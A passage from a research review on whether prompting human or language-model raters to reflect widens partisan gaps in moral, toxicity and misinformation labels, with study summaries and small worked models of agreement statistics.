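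One group then spent seven minutes reflecting alone in writing. The instructions asked them to describe their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew, what they did not know, what they might be assuming, and how someone with an opposing view might reason. This is more balanced than asking people to list reasons for their own side. A comparison group watched an unrelated seven-minute video.

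Afterwards, the people who had reflected held more extreme positions than those who had watched the video. The average difference was 0.13 points on the scale from 0 to 3 (d = 0.14, p = 0.041), where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. That is equivalent to 13 of every 100 people who reflected moving one point further from the middle.

Their self-rated understanding of the policy was also lower than in the video group (d = −0.20, p = 0.005). About 42% of them had admitted in writing that they lacked some relevant knowledge, and the drop came from these people. Fernbach and colleagues assumed that people become more moderate when they recognise their ignorance. In this experiment, as in Crawford and Ruscio's, people lost confidence in their understanding without becoming more moderate. Li and colleagues say they can't explain how the same exercise could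 lower people's self-rated understanding and make their views more extreme.

Imagining an opponent's reasoning had little visible effect. People who reflected alone reported no more empathy for the other side (d = −0.07) and no better understanding of its reasons (d = 0.00) than the video group. People can answer "how might someone disagree?" with a single perfunctory sentence. One participant who strongly opposed facial recognition wrote a paragraph about police abuse and ended by supposing that the technology helps find missing persons.

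The result on extremity is weak evidence. The researchers had planned to test the quality of a later group discussion and treated the survey answers as exploratory. They compared three pairs of conditions on six survey measures, without correcting for the number of tests. About one of these 18 comparisons would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Six did, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but the result on extremity was the least convincing of the six, and none would survive a standard correction. The extremity measure also concerned views on public policy, not moral judgments of someone's conduct, and the researchers did not report a gap between Democrats and Republicans.

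A third group answered the same questions in a seven-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral. Its positions were not reliably more extreme than the video group's (d = 0.06, p = 0.34), but they also did not differ reliably from those of people who reflected alone (d = −0.07, p = 0.29), so the experiment does not show that a chatbot prevents polarization.

Everyone then joined a ten-minute text discussion with two other participants who had done the same task. Afterwards, people who had reflected alone were no more extreme than people who had watched the video (d = 0.01). This fits Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason better when others can object. The composition of the group seemed to matter more. Extremity rose from 2.08 to 2.39 in groups where everybody started on the same side, but only from 1.92 to 1.96 in mixed groups. The researchers did not assign people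 to one-sided groups at random. These groups arose mostly on the broadcasting question, where opinion was lopsided, so part of the contrast may come from the topic, although the contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and starting position.

### Which kinds of reflection widened a gap

The experiments divide fairly clearly by what participants did.

| What people did | Effect on positions | How reliable |
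|---|---|---|
| Thought about something, undistracted | More extreme, sometimes only slightly | Repeated often, but much of it on subjects other than politics |
| Judged headlines with more time | Same partisan gap, less belief in false headlines | One experiment, 1,635 people |
| Judged climate arguments with more time | Closer to prior beliefs, no added partisanship beyond them | One experiment, which measured prior beliefs |
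| Explained how a policy works | 0.13 points less extreme at first, then no change, then more extreme | Two replications failed; may hold for issues judged by consequences |
| Listed reasons after taking a position | No change in one study, stronger beliefs in another | Mixed |
| Listed reasons before taking a position | No change in disagreement | Precise, and repeated in a second sample |
| Researched a topic for ten minutes | Political bias remained | No comparison group without research |
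| Reflected alone in writing for seven minutes | 0.13 points more extreme | Exploratory, uncorrected and not yet repeated |

None of these experiments shows that more reflection makes partisans defend their party more. Where reflection did push people apart, it made them more extreme in the direction they already leaned, and how much that widens a partisan gap depends on how closely those leanings follow party. Suppose everyone moves 0.13 points outwards, as in Li's experiment, and a share p of each party starts on that party's usual side. The gap between the two parties' averages then grows by:

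2 × 0.13 × (2p − 1)

If 80% of Democrats oppose a policy and 80% of Republicans support it, the gap grows by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. If both shares are 60%, it grows by 0.05 points. Neither increase would be easy to see in a few hundred labels, and yes-or-no labels would not show the shift at all.

I therefore expect a plain instruction to reflect alone to widen partisan gaps slightly or not at all. The risk seems greatest when people give an answer and then write a defence of it, although the evidence for this comes from comparing studies that differ in other ways. Only giving people more time has the best record, since it made them more accurate at judging headlines and didn't change the partisan gap.

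## Political bias in labels from human and model raters

If simply asking partisans to reflect moves them apart by a fraction of a point at most, the importance of that effect depends on how far apart raters already are. Studies of toxicity labels, election posts and news articles give a rough estimate of that gap. One of them also found that liberal and conservative raters moved closer together when asked to look for evidence before answering. The findings on language models as raters are newer and harder to reconcile.

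### Raters' beliefs and toxicity labels

Developers use toxicity labels to train filters that detect hateful or abusive posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) investigated whose beliefs these labels reflect. In their main study, 641 American Mechanical Turk workers, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as not wanting a Black doctor. Five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swear words not aimed at any group. The workers then answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

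Conservative workers rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Political leaning therefore accounts for about 14% and 19% of the differences between raters (the squared correlations). Specific beliefs predicted the ratings better. Workers who denied racial inequality or resented minorities gave lower ratings for racism (−0.57), and workers who thought hate speech harms its targets gave higher ones (0.53).

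Conservatives were more tolerant than liberals of only some posts. They tended to rate the posts in African American English as more toxic than liberals did, and people with conservative and traditionalist attitudes were harsher on swearing. The direction of the difference depends on the post, so a project could not correct for politics by adding a fixed amount to every conservative's rating.

These correlations probably overstate the effect on a single label because they use each worker's average over five posts, which smooths out careless or odd answers. Sap and colleagues ran another study, closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 workers, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Racial attitudes still predicted the ratings of prejudiced posts, but more weakly, and no association with political leaning reached or approached significance. This study had fewer raters and measured each attitude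 with one question, so it was also less able to detect a moderate effect.

Sap and colleagues asked workers for their own perceptions and deliberately gave them no definition of toxicity. A conservative who finds a post inoffensive and says so has therefore answered correctly, and there is no mistake for reflection to correct. The disagreement still matters to developers of toxicity detectors. Sap and colleagues found that the scores PerspectiveAPI, a widely used detector, gave to prejudiced posts matched the ratings of workers with more racist beliefs better than those of other workers.

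Party is only one source of such divisions, and perhaps not the main one. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tested which rater characteristics could explain why some posts split raters into opposing groups. Ethnicity consistently divided raters in every toxicity dataset examined except that of Sap and colleagues. The further apart two groups were in religion or in their opinions about toxicity, the more divided their ratings tended to be.

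Raters' labels also depend on whether they belong to the group a post targets, but members don't always rate posts as more toxic than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. The researchers suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about the last three groups and sometimes overestimate the harm. A liberal rater who reflects on how hurtful a post must be could therefore judge it less like the people it targets do.

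### Political opinions in tasks with written rules

Many projects give raters a definition to apply, which should leave less room for politics. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju tested whether it does in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*. Workers first receive guidelines and examples on how biased wording differs from neutral wording. They then label statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, as "biased" or "neutral". For each topic, two statements support a central claim and two oppose it. Afterwards, the workers say how strongly they agree with each topic's central claim.

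Hube and colleagues expected people to label a statement as neutral more often if they agreed with it. Someone who wants abortion banned might see nothing loaded in a sentence that calls it murder. Unlike in the toxicity study, the influence of opinion is an error here, because the guidelines concern wording and not whether the statement is right. In the full study, published in 2019, workers with strong opinions did tend to give biased labels, and experienced workers also could not set their opinions aside. Similarly, members of the public divided over Kahan's statutes even though they had the text in front of them.

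*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) suggests that the effect of raters' political affiliation varies with how much interpretation a label requires. Democratic, Republican and independent raters labeled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Their affiliation significantly affected how they classified the subject of a comment (p < 0.001), but had no detectable effect on whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated (p = 0.43) or regretted it (p = 0.21).

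Even when labeling the subject of a comment, Democrats and Republicans differed little compared with the ordinary disagreement among raters. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.51 among all raters and 0.51 between the two parties. If party had been a major cause of disagreement, agreement across party lines should have been noticeably lower. Most of the disagreement would apparently remain if every rater belonged to the same party.

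Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, found a larger association between raters' ideology and their labels for posts about the 2024 presidential election. Mechanical Turk workers used written definitions to label 1,000 posts from X for conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The association, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 for speculation and 0.17 for hate speech. If there were two equally large camps and half of all posts received the label, a value of 0.27 would mean that one camp applied the label 63.5% of the time and the other 36.5%.

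But only 34 people produced these labels, each judging about 88 posts on average. In a group this small, a few workers with unusual habits, such as calling every prediction speculation, could create an association between ideology and labels. The study is better evidence that a small pool of raters can produce politically uneven labels than that liberals and conservatives generally differ this much.

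### Looking for evidence before judging

Unlike these studies, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) tried to change how raters reached their labels. The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of three versions of a task. In each, workers rated how misleading news articles were, some of them false, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (false or extremely misleading).

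In the version without research, workers opened the article and rated it. In the individual version, they first had to search the web for evidence for or against the article and paste in the best link they found. In the collective version, they read up to four links that workers in the individual version had submitted, including the most popular link among liberals, among moderates and among conservatives. In each version, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each article.

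For each of 368 articles, the researchers averaged the liberal ratings and the conservative ratings separately, then calculated how strongly the two averages correlated. A higher correlation means the two sides agreed more about which articles were misleading. The articles came from two collections put together for other studies.

| Articles | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
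| All | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| First collection, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| First collection, not political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Second collection | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Both kinds of research brought the sides closer overall, most of all for political articles in the first collection. In the second collection, research barely changed the correlation. A plausible reason is that searching helps most when there is something definite to look up. The first collection included only articles with a factual claim in the headline or opening lines, while the second consisted of popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, whether or not they made such a claim.

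A correlation between averages can rise simply because people answer less carelessly. This probably explains only a small part of the change. From the agreement between individual raters (r), a standard formula predicts how strongly the averages of two random groups of 18 would correlate:

18r / (1 + 17r)

Agreement between individuals was 0.42 without research and 0.51 with shared links, which gives 0.93 and 0.95 for group averages. Lower noise would therefore raise the correlation between liberals and conservatives by about 0.02, but it rose by 0.085. These correlations measure agreement about the ranking of articles, not their absolute level. If conservatives rated every article one point lower than liberals, the two averages would still correlate perfectly.

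The ratings also became more accurate when compared with those of four journalists who did their own research. Without research, it took about eight workers to predict a journalist's rating as well as another journalist could, but with individual search it took between three and four. In every version, liberal workers' ratings were closer to the journalists' than conservative workers' ratings were. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this reflects the workers' expertise or political views that the liberals and journalists shared.

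The individual version had longer instructions, and only 28% of the people assigned to it passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% in the version without research. Those who remained may therefore have been more diligent. The two sides also moved closer together in the collective version, where 39% passed, so a difference in who remained is less likely to explain that result. Workers in both research versions earned $1 per article instead of 50 cents, which may also have encouraged effort.

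### Why searching outward differs from reflecting inward

Someone who reflects alone can draw only on what they already know and, according to Kunda, may search it selectively. Outside evidence can add a fact that neither side had. If an article quotes an invented statistic, a liberal and a conservative who look it up will probably both find that it was invented, even if they first reacted to the article differently.

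A person who is reflecting can stop as soon as the answer feels right, but workers in Resnick's individual version had to finish a search and submit a link before they could rate the article.

People can search selectively too, by choosing search terms that favour their side or reading only familiar sources. The shared links made this harder because they included links popular among conservatives and links popular among liberals. This may be why individual raters agreed more with each other in that version. However, the average ratings of large groups predicted the journalists' ratings better when each worker had searched alone. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who all read the same few links make the same mistakes, which averaging does not cancel out.

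The search also has to be about the specific claim. Resnick's workers looked for evidence about the article they were about to rate, while participants in Connor and colleagues' experiment read about a subject in general.

Evidence helps raters with only the factual part of a moral label. When raters disagree because of their values or experience, Resnick and colleagues think a labelling process might aim to reveal the disagreement instead of removing it.

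### The closest experiment on asking raters to reflect

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to reflect or not and then measured the partisan gap in their moral labels. The closest one, *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement* (Duan, Ho and Yin, 2022), measured a racial gap. Mechanical Turk workers read short profiles of real criminal defendants, including their race, age, charge and number of prior charges, and estimated the risk that each would reoffend within two years. They earned a bonus for accuracy.

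Workers in a comparison group gave one estimate per defendant. Three other groups gave an estimate, did an exercise that encouraged reflection, and then gave a final estimate:

- The "rethink" group spent at least 15 more seconds on the case.
- The "competing hypothesis" group considered whether the opposite prediction might be right and selected the facts that supported it.
- The "counterfactual" group estimated the risk for an imaginary defendant who was identical except for being of the other race.

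Three other groups received feedback instead. One saw other workers' predictions, another saw a machine learning model's prediction, and the third saw the true outcome. The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first run, with 949 workers, equal numbers of Black and white defendants had reoffended. In the second, with 910 workers, Black defendants had reoffended more often, as in the underlying data.

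Reflection did not significantly change the gap in how workers treated Black and white defendants in either run. In the first run, the comparison group predicted reoffending 1.3 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 1.6 points in the rethink group, 3.6 in the competing hypothesis group and 6.5 in the counterfactual group. Chance could easily produce these differences between groups. There was little bias to remove, and with about 135 workers per group, the experiment could have missed modest effects in either direction.

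The researchers also examined a few cases on which Black and white participants in an earlier study had disagreed sharply, with each group more lenient towards defendants of its own race. On these cases, the comparison group did treat Black defendants more harshly. Of the exercises and feedback tested, only the machine learning prediction stood out. It came from a model built to make false alarms equally common for both races, and workers who saw it had a smaller racial gap than those who considered the opposite prediction or imagined a defendant of the other race. Asking people to consider the opposite had removed bias in the experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston that Kunda reviewed, but its poor result here is a reason not to rely on it.

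Reflection changed how often workers predicted reoffending. Workers who rethought a case predicted it significantly less often than the comparison group in the first run, and slightly more often in the second. They changed their answers without becoming measurably less biased, as did the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect.

Workers also took the Cognitive Reflection Test. High scorers were more accurate and less strict than low scorers, but their judgments were less fair to Black defendants, which surprised the researchers. Motivated numeracy theory predicts the same pattern, but with political party in place of race. In the second run, accuracy may explain part of the difference in fairness, since a good predictor would flag Black defendants more often when they had reoffended more often. The exercises and feedback also affected high scorers more, so a project that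 recruits reflective people may see larger effects from its instructions, wanted or not.

Raters in the experiment made predictions, not moral judgments, and the experiment did not compare Democrats with Republicans. Researchers could still adapt its design for the missing study of political bias in moral judgments by replacing the profiles with politically charged cases and recording each rater's party.

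### Language models with a political identity

Projects increasingly use language models as raters because they are fast and cheap. Wang and colleagues, for example, had six models label nearly 100,000 election posts and combined the labels of the best three by majority vote. The models agreed with each other somewhat more than the human workers did (0.70 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement).

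Agreement between models is not evidence of neutrality, because models that share a political slant will agree with each other, and a majority vote will preserve the slant. Comparing models with human labels does not solve this. The models did best on speculation, where they identified 90% of the posts that workers had labelled as speculation, but the workers' labels for speculation varied with their ideology.

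Some projects instead assign a model a persona, instructing it to answer as a particular kind of person. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether this reproduces partisan bias. They gave eight models eight personas based on political and social characteristics. The models judged whether news headlines were true and interpreted tables of evidence like those in Kahan's gun-control experiment.

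Personas reduced the models' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by up to 9%. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control evidence correctly when the correct answer suited that persona's politics. These are the largest effects, so typical ones were smaller. The 90% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% correct or from 40% to 76%. Prompts designed to reduce the bias were largely ineffective.

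This is probably not motivated reasoning in the human sense. A model told to be a conservative may misread the table because it is imitating how it expects a conservative to answer. An earlier study, *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), found that personas affect reasoning even on tasks where they should be irrelevant. Models told to answer as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on average than those told to answer as an able-bodied person. This gap apparently came from a stereotype the models had learned, not from a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

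The cause of the slant may not matter much for labelling, because the labels are slanted either way. But it does matter when researchers try to simulate a politically balanced panel by assigning half of their model raters to each party. Such a panel could exaggerate the partisan gap, since its labels would reflect the model's stereotypes of partisans rather than the views of real partisans.

### Do models respond to motives as people do?

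Models without a persona behave differently. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) repeated four political experiments with ten models from five companies. In one of the original experiments, people read about an energy law. Some expected to justify their party affiliation later, which pushed their opinions towards their party's position. Others expected to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them aim for accuracy and did not change their opinions. The other three experiments used cues such as politicised scientific information or descriptions of how divided the parties were.

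Pate and colleagues gave the models the same texts and questions as people and compared how the two groups' average answers varied across conditions. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two sets of results have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Of the 22 comparisons with enough answers to analyse, only three were significant and positive, and the highest tau was 0.53. The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did.

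The researchers asked some of the models to give reasons along with their answers, and in one experiment they gave some models demographic personas. The answers changed but still did not resemble the human results. This is the closest thing to a 2026 test of whether explicit reasoning makes a model more partisan, though the researchers did not analyse the written reasons.

Despite this result, the models may still be politically biased. A model that leans left to the same degree in every condition would show a large political bias but no response to motives. Pate and colleagues describe a left-leaning bias in language models as well established, which is why they compared the models with Democratic respondents where the original studies reported results by party.

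Pate and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Dash and colleagues, because Dash and colleagues gave the models a side to take, while Pate and colleagues mostly changed the circumstances of a model that had no assigned side. The results for demographic personas are harder to reconcile, but that check covered only one experiment, about fracking and carbon nanotubes, and had no correct answers to score. Together, the two studies suggest that an explicit political identity is more likely to slant a model's factual judgments than a hint that it will have to defend its party.

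Refusals complicate the use of models as raters on political questions. Only three of the ten models answered often enough in all four experiments, and four of the five models designed to reason before answering fell short in at least two. Refusals also depended on the information in the prompt. If a model refuses to label some political cases more often than others, the remaining labels can be unbalanced even if each one is sound.

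### A theory of how identity steers a chain of reasoning

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, have proposed an explanation for how more reasoning could increase bias, both in people and in simulations built from language models. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, they describe human thought as working like a language model, producing each step by continuing from what came before. In their view, people usually act by implicitly answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They treat quick judgments as short continuations and deliberation as a long chain of them.

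An identity that becomes active at the start is part of the context for every later step. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined participant in Kahan's experiment who supports gun control. She notes her political identity, looks at the table and sees that most cities with a ban had less crime, which fits what she believes. She then remembers that she should compare proportions, calculates them and finds that cities without a ban did better. She decides she has probably misunderstood the numbers, then thinks of a reason to discount them, which is that the two groups of cities may have differed from the start. She concludes that the ban worked.

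Her objection to the comparison is reasonable in general, which makes the rationalization hard to spot. A reader who checks only whether each step sounds plausible might accept it. The bias is in when she raises the objection, since she probably would not have thought of it if the calculation had favoured the ban.

Kahan's numerate partisan stops before calculating, whereas this one calculates and then explains away an unwelcome result. Asking partisans to reflect, for example by telling them to check the proportions, might therefore help those who stop too early, but those who explain away unwelcome results would dismiss the new result too.

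A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how longer reasoning could then widen the gap. Let q be the probability that a rater does the calculation correctly, and d the probability that they dismiss the result if it is unwelcome. Assume that anyone who does not calculate gets the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is q when it is welcome and q(1 − d) when it is unwelcome, so the partisan gap is:

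q − q(1 − d) = qd

With d = 0.3, raising q from 0.4 to 0.9 widens the gap from 12 to 27 percentage points and raises accuracy on unwelcome answers from 28% to 63%. If reflection instead reduced d, because the rater noticed how convenient the objection was, the gap could shrink. The theory does not determine which change would be larger.

Leibo and colleagues present no experiments with people or models to support this account. They rely on Kahan's finding that numeracy makes such rationalization easier, but most later studies did not reproduce it. They also cite an experiment by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007), in which distracting people removed their rationalizations but did not change their moral judgments. Haidt had proposed a similar test in 2001 and predicted this result. It suggests that when a verdict rests on a gut reaction, a longer chain of reasoning may add a justification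 without changing the label.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms that a person can state and consult from norms that repetition has made automatic, and argue that reflection rarely changes the automatic ones. They compare this to language models, in which training changes behaviour more reliably than an instruction in the prompt does. If they are right, telling a model rater to think carefully would do little about a political slant it acquired in training.

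No 2026 study appears to have tested whether reasoning longer changes the political slant of current models' moral labels. Pate and colleagues used mostly small models, all released before the strongest systems now available, so their results may not carry over to newer models. The effect of reasoning would be easier to test in models than in people. Researchers could give a model the same case with and without reasoning, or two versions with the parties reversed, in separate conversations so that it has no memory of its first verdict. The students who judged both of Uhlmann's trolley stories, by contrast, seem to have repeated their first verdict to be consistent.

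## When asking raters to reflect would entrench bias

A reflection step would probably widen the partisan gap only slightly, if at all. But if it did harm, the checks that labelling teams normally run would not reveal it, and might even make it look like an improvement. An exaggerated example with invented numbers shows why.

### A wider gap that passes the quality check

Suppose side A condemns an act 65% of the time and side B 35% of the time, and that after a reflection step the figures are 80% and 20%. The partisan gap has doubled from 30 to 60 points, a far larger increase than any experiment that induced reflection has found.

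| | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan gap | 30 points | 60 points |
| Pool with 70% side A: share condemning | 56% | 62% |
| Same pool: majority of five raters condemns | 61% | 72% |
| Same pool: two random raters agree | 51% | 53% |
| Balanced pool: share condemning | 50% | 50% |
| Balanced pool: two random raters agree | 50% | 50% |
| Two raters from the same side agree | 54.5% | 68% |
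| Two raters from opposite sides agree | 45.5% | 32% |

In the pool with 70% side A, the share of raters who condemn the act before reflection is 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35% = 56%. A majority vote of five randomly drawn raters would then label the act "wrong" about 61% of the time. Reflection raises the share who condemn the act by 6 points but the chance of a "wrong" label by 11, because a majority vote amplifies the lead an answer already has.

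Two raters agree if both condemn the act or neither does, so before reflection they agree in 0.56² + 0.44² = 51% of cases. The rise to 53% after reflection would probably look like an improvement. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), people who work with labelled data usually assume it is reliable when several raters agree, and treat high agreement as a sign of clear instructions.

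Many teams use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha would not rise on this item alone, because raters who lean more heavily to one answer also agree more often by chance. But if side A were harsher on half of the acts in a batch and side B on the other half, at the same rates, alpha would rise from 0.01 to 0.06. Both values are very low, but most batches also contain many items on which everybody agrees, so the team would see a single respectable figure rise slightly.

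Raters can agree and still be wrong because they share a systematic bias, as *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) notes. They can also converge without anyone knowing whether the new labels are better. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.68, whereas the correlations between raters in the first round had all been weak. Each rater's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's than with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42).

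In the balanced pool, neither the average nor the overall agreement changes, so a team that looked only at those figures would conclude that reflection had done nothing. It would have to split the raters by side to see that agreement had risen within each side and fallen between them. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* split its raters this way and calculated kappa for each pair of political affiliations. On whether a commenter regretted being vaccinated, kappa was 0.50 between Democrats and independents but 0.37 between Republicans and independents, even though a separate test found no systematic effect of affiliation. Differences of this size are therefore hard to interpret without many labels.

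### The same gap from fewer random errors

The widening in the example does not require anyone to defend their party. Suppose that every rater on side A leans slightly towards condemning the act, and that this leaning never changes. Each time a rater answers, a random error pushes them one way or the other, because they misread a word or were thinking about something else. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then:

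share condemning = Φ(m / s)

A rater condemns the act with probability Φ(m/s), where m is the leaning of the rater's side, s is the standard deviation of the error, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With m = 0.385 and s = 1, side A condemns the act 65% of the time. If reflection makes people more careful and s falls to about 0.46, that share rises to 80%. For side B, with m = −0.385, the share falls from 35% to 20%. The gap between the sides doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points, although no rater has changed their view or wished for a particular conclusion.

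One estimate of the random error in moral judgments comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, with 82 participants, people repeated their choice about 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs, but departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on controversial ones. Most of these departures were not misclicks, since participants could go back before confirming each choice and did so in under 2% of trials.

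If raters depart from their usual verdict with probability e, the observed gap is (1 − 2e) times the gap between the usual verdicts. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put this error rate at around 10 to 18% on controversial pairs. At those rates, an observed gap of 30 points would mean a gap of 38 to 47 points between the usual verdicts, and removing every error through reflection could not widen the observed gap beyond that. Widening it from 30 points to 60 by removing errors would require an error rate of 25%.

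*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* gives a lower estimate. In that study, 288 people rated the same dilemmas twice, about a week apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.66, and 14% of the ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale. If the same correlation held within each side, about a third of the variation in answers would be error, and removing all of it would raise side A only from 65% to 68%. Random error could therefore plausibly explain a modest widening of the gap, but not a doubling, at least among people who answer at their own pace.

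Hurried people are probably less consistent. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a common theory that people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so people who stop earlier should make more errors. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* estimates considerably more noise in choices under time pressure in several treatments, which fits this theory.

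Some evidence points the other way. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* reports experiments in which time pressure strengthened people's existing preferences for selfish or generous options, and delay weakened them. The researchers propose that people start out leaning towards their habitual option, which matters more when they have little time to move away from it. If partisans likewise start near their party's usual answer, more time would narrow the gap between parties. A team can't assume that reflection will affect random error in the way the simple model predicts.

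### Entrenched bias or sincere values

Reflection might also widen the gap by helping people work out what they value. Two raters who answer casually may both call a strike by nurses "not wrong". After some thought, one may decide that it is always wrong to abandon patients, while the other may decide that workers without a right to strike are not free. If such views differ by party, the gap grows, and the new labels match the raters' values better than the old ones did.

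A wider gap between political groups, or their failure to converge after seeing the other side's evidence, does not show that people are rationalizing, because they may be weighing the evidence sincerely. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, Kahan notes that people with strong prior beliefs may give unwelcome evidence its proper weight and still keep their position, though with less confidence. Bago and colleagues likewise could not tell whether participants in their experiments on climate arguments were rationalizing or sincerely trying to judge the evidence.

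A team needs to know whether reflection entrenched a bias or clarified sincere values, because the remedies conflict. If it entrenched a bias, the labels from before the reflection step are better, and the team should remove or change the step. If it clarified sincere values, the later labels are better, and removing the step would only bring back the noise. In that case, the team would have to decide how to handle a real disagreement.

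One option is to stop merging the labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a model that learns to predict each rater's labels separately, which preserves the disagreement in training. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) applies the idea of individual perspectives to the moral content of tweets, which 23 trained raters had labelled with only low to moderate agreement. But if the labels came from rationalization, this approach preserves a prejudice as though it were a considered perspective. Treating sincere values as bias is just as harmful, because the team would then press a minority to give up a view it holds for good reasons.

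### Conditions that make entrenchment more likely

The evidence for the following conditions varies a lot. Some make reflection more likely to widen the gap between the political sides, while others make a gap of a given size more damaging to the final labels.

#### An item that signals political identity

Reflection can entrench more bias when the sides already lean in different directions. Kahan expects this on issues such as climate change, gun control, nuclear power, the HPV vaccine and fracking. Partisans differ on some of these issues, and the evidence for that is good. The evidence that thinking harder drives them further apart is weak, because Stagnaro and colleagues found that partisan differences did not grow with numeracy across five political topics.

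Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, devised a test for motivated reasoning that uses realistic information. They told Americans which party's figures had endorsed a ballot proposition and gave them reasons for or against it, randomising which came first. A rational person should reach the same view in either order, but someone who wants their party to be right will read the reasons differently if they already know where the party stands.

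The order made no difference. The estimates tended to be in the opposite direction from what motivated reasoning predicts, and they were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect. Participants did rely on the endorsements, which moved their intended votes more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. So a party cue can shift a verdict without distorting how people think about the arguments. A team should worry about cues in an item's text, such as a politician's name, whether or not it asks raters to reflect.

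Items without political meaning carry little risk. Where nearly everyone agrees, as on the uncontroversial kidney cases, reflection has almost nothing to change and only adds cost. Teams may be poor at guessing which items are political, since Pennycook and colleagues found that most issues people had called divisive were barely partisan.

#### A verdict given before the reflection

This condition has the best experimental support, though the support is indirect. In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari removed the party information and randomly assigned people to write an argument for or against a proposition. Some learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards.

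People who learned which side they would argue only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Both groups had the same information and writing task, so the extra difference must come from reading the information while knowing which side they would have to defend. Little and Nunnari think people paid more attention to whatever helped their case. Their evidence for this is only suggestive. People's views had already begun to drift while they read, but a planned test of memory was not significant.

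The effect did not vary much with party, strength of party attachment or prior beliefs, and the researchers tentatively conclude that the situation matters more than the person. A rater who has just clicked "wrong" and must justify it is in a similar situation, except that raters choose their own verdict. The comparison therefore supports Stanley and colleagues' suspicion that an early commitment made people defensive in their experiments.

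To avoid entrenching bias, raters can be asked to reflect first and give only one verdict. Blumenau's large experiment used that order and found no change in disagreement. The instructions should also ask raters to evaluate the case rather than defend their answer.

#### Listing reasons alone

Findings on solitary reasoning conflict. It strengthened people's beliefs in Crawford and Ruscio's experiments but did not change them in Blumenau's. Little and Nunnari's two experiments suggest why, since people who read alone to evaluate showed no sign of motivated reasoning, while people who read alone to argue did. Whether raters reason alone may matter less than whether they see themselves as advocates.

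Talking to people with other views may undo any effect of reflecting alone, as the discussions in Li's experiment suggest, but a labelling project would have to form mixed groups deliberately. Discussion also makes the labels in a group depend on each other, so five labels from one conversation carry less information than five independent ones.

#### No outside evidence and no answer key

When people think longer without learning anything new, they can reason only from their existing beliefs. Bago and colleagues showed how this affects the factual part of a judgment. In their two experiments, people who accepted human-caused climate change agreed with sceptical arguments about 8 points less when they had time to think than when they were hurried, while people who denied it agreed with the same arguments 13 and 10 points more. Republicans moved in both directions, depending on what they already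 believed about climate change.

Time to think thus moved deniers further from the scientific evidence. It also increased the influence of prior beliefs, most of all on unfamiliar arguments (the correlation between an argument's familiarity and the size of the effect was −0.64). A team should therefore be especially careful about asking raters to reflect on items about new or obscure controversies, where they have no settled answer but many related beliefs to draw on.

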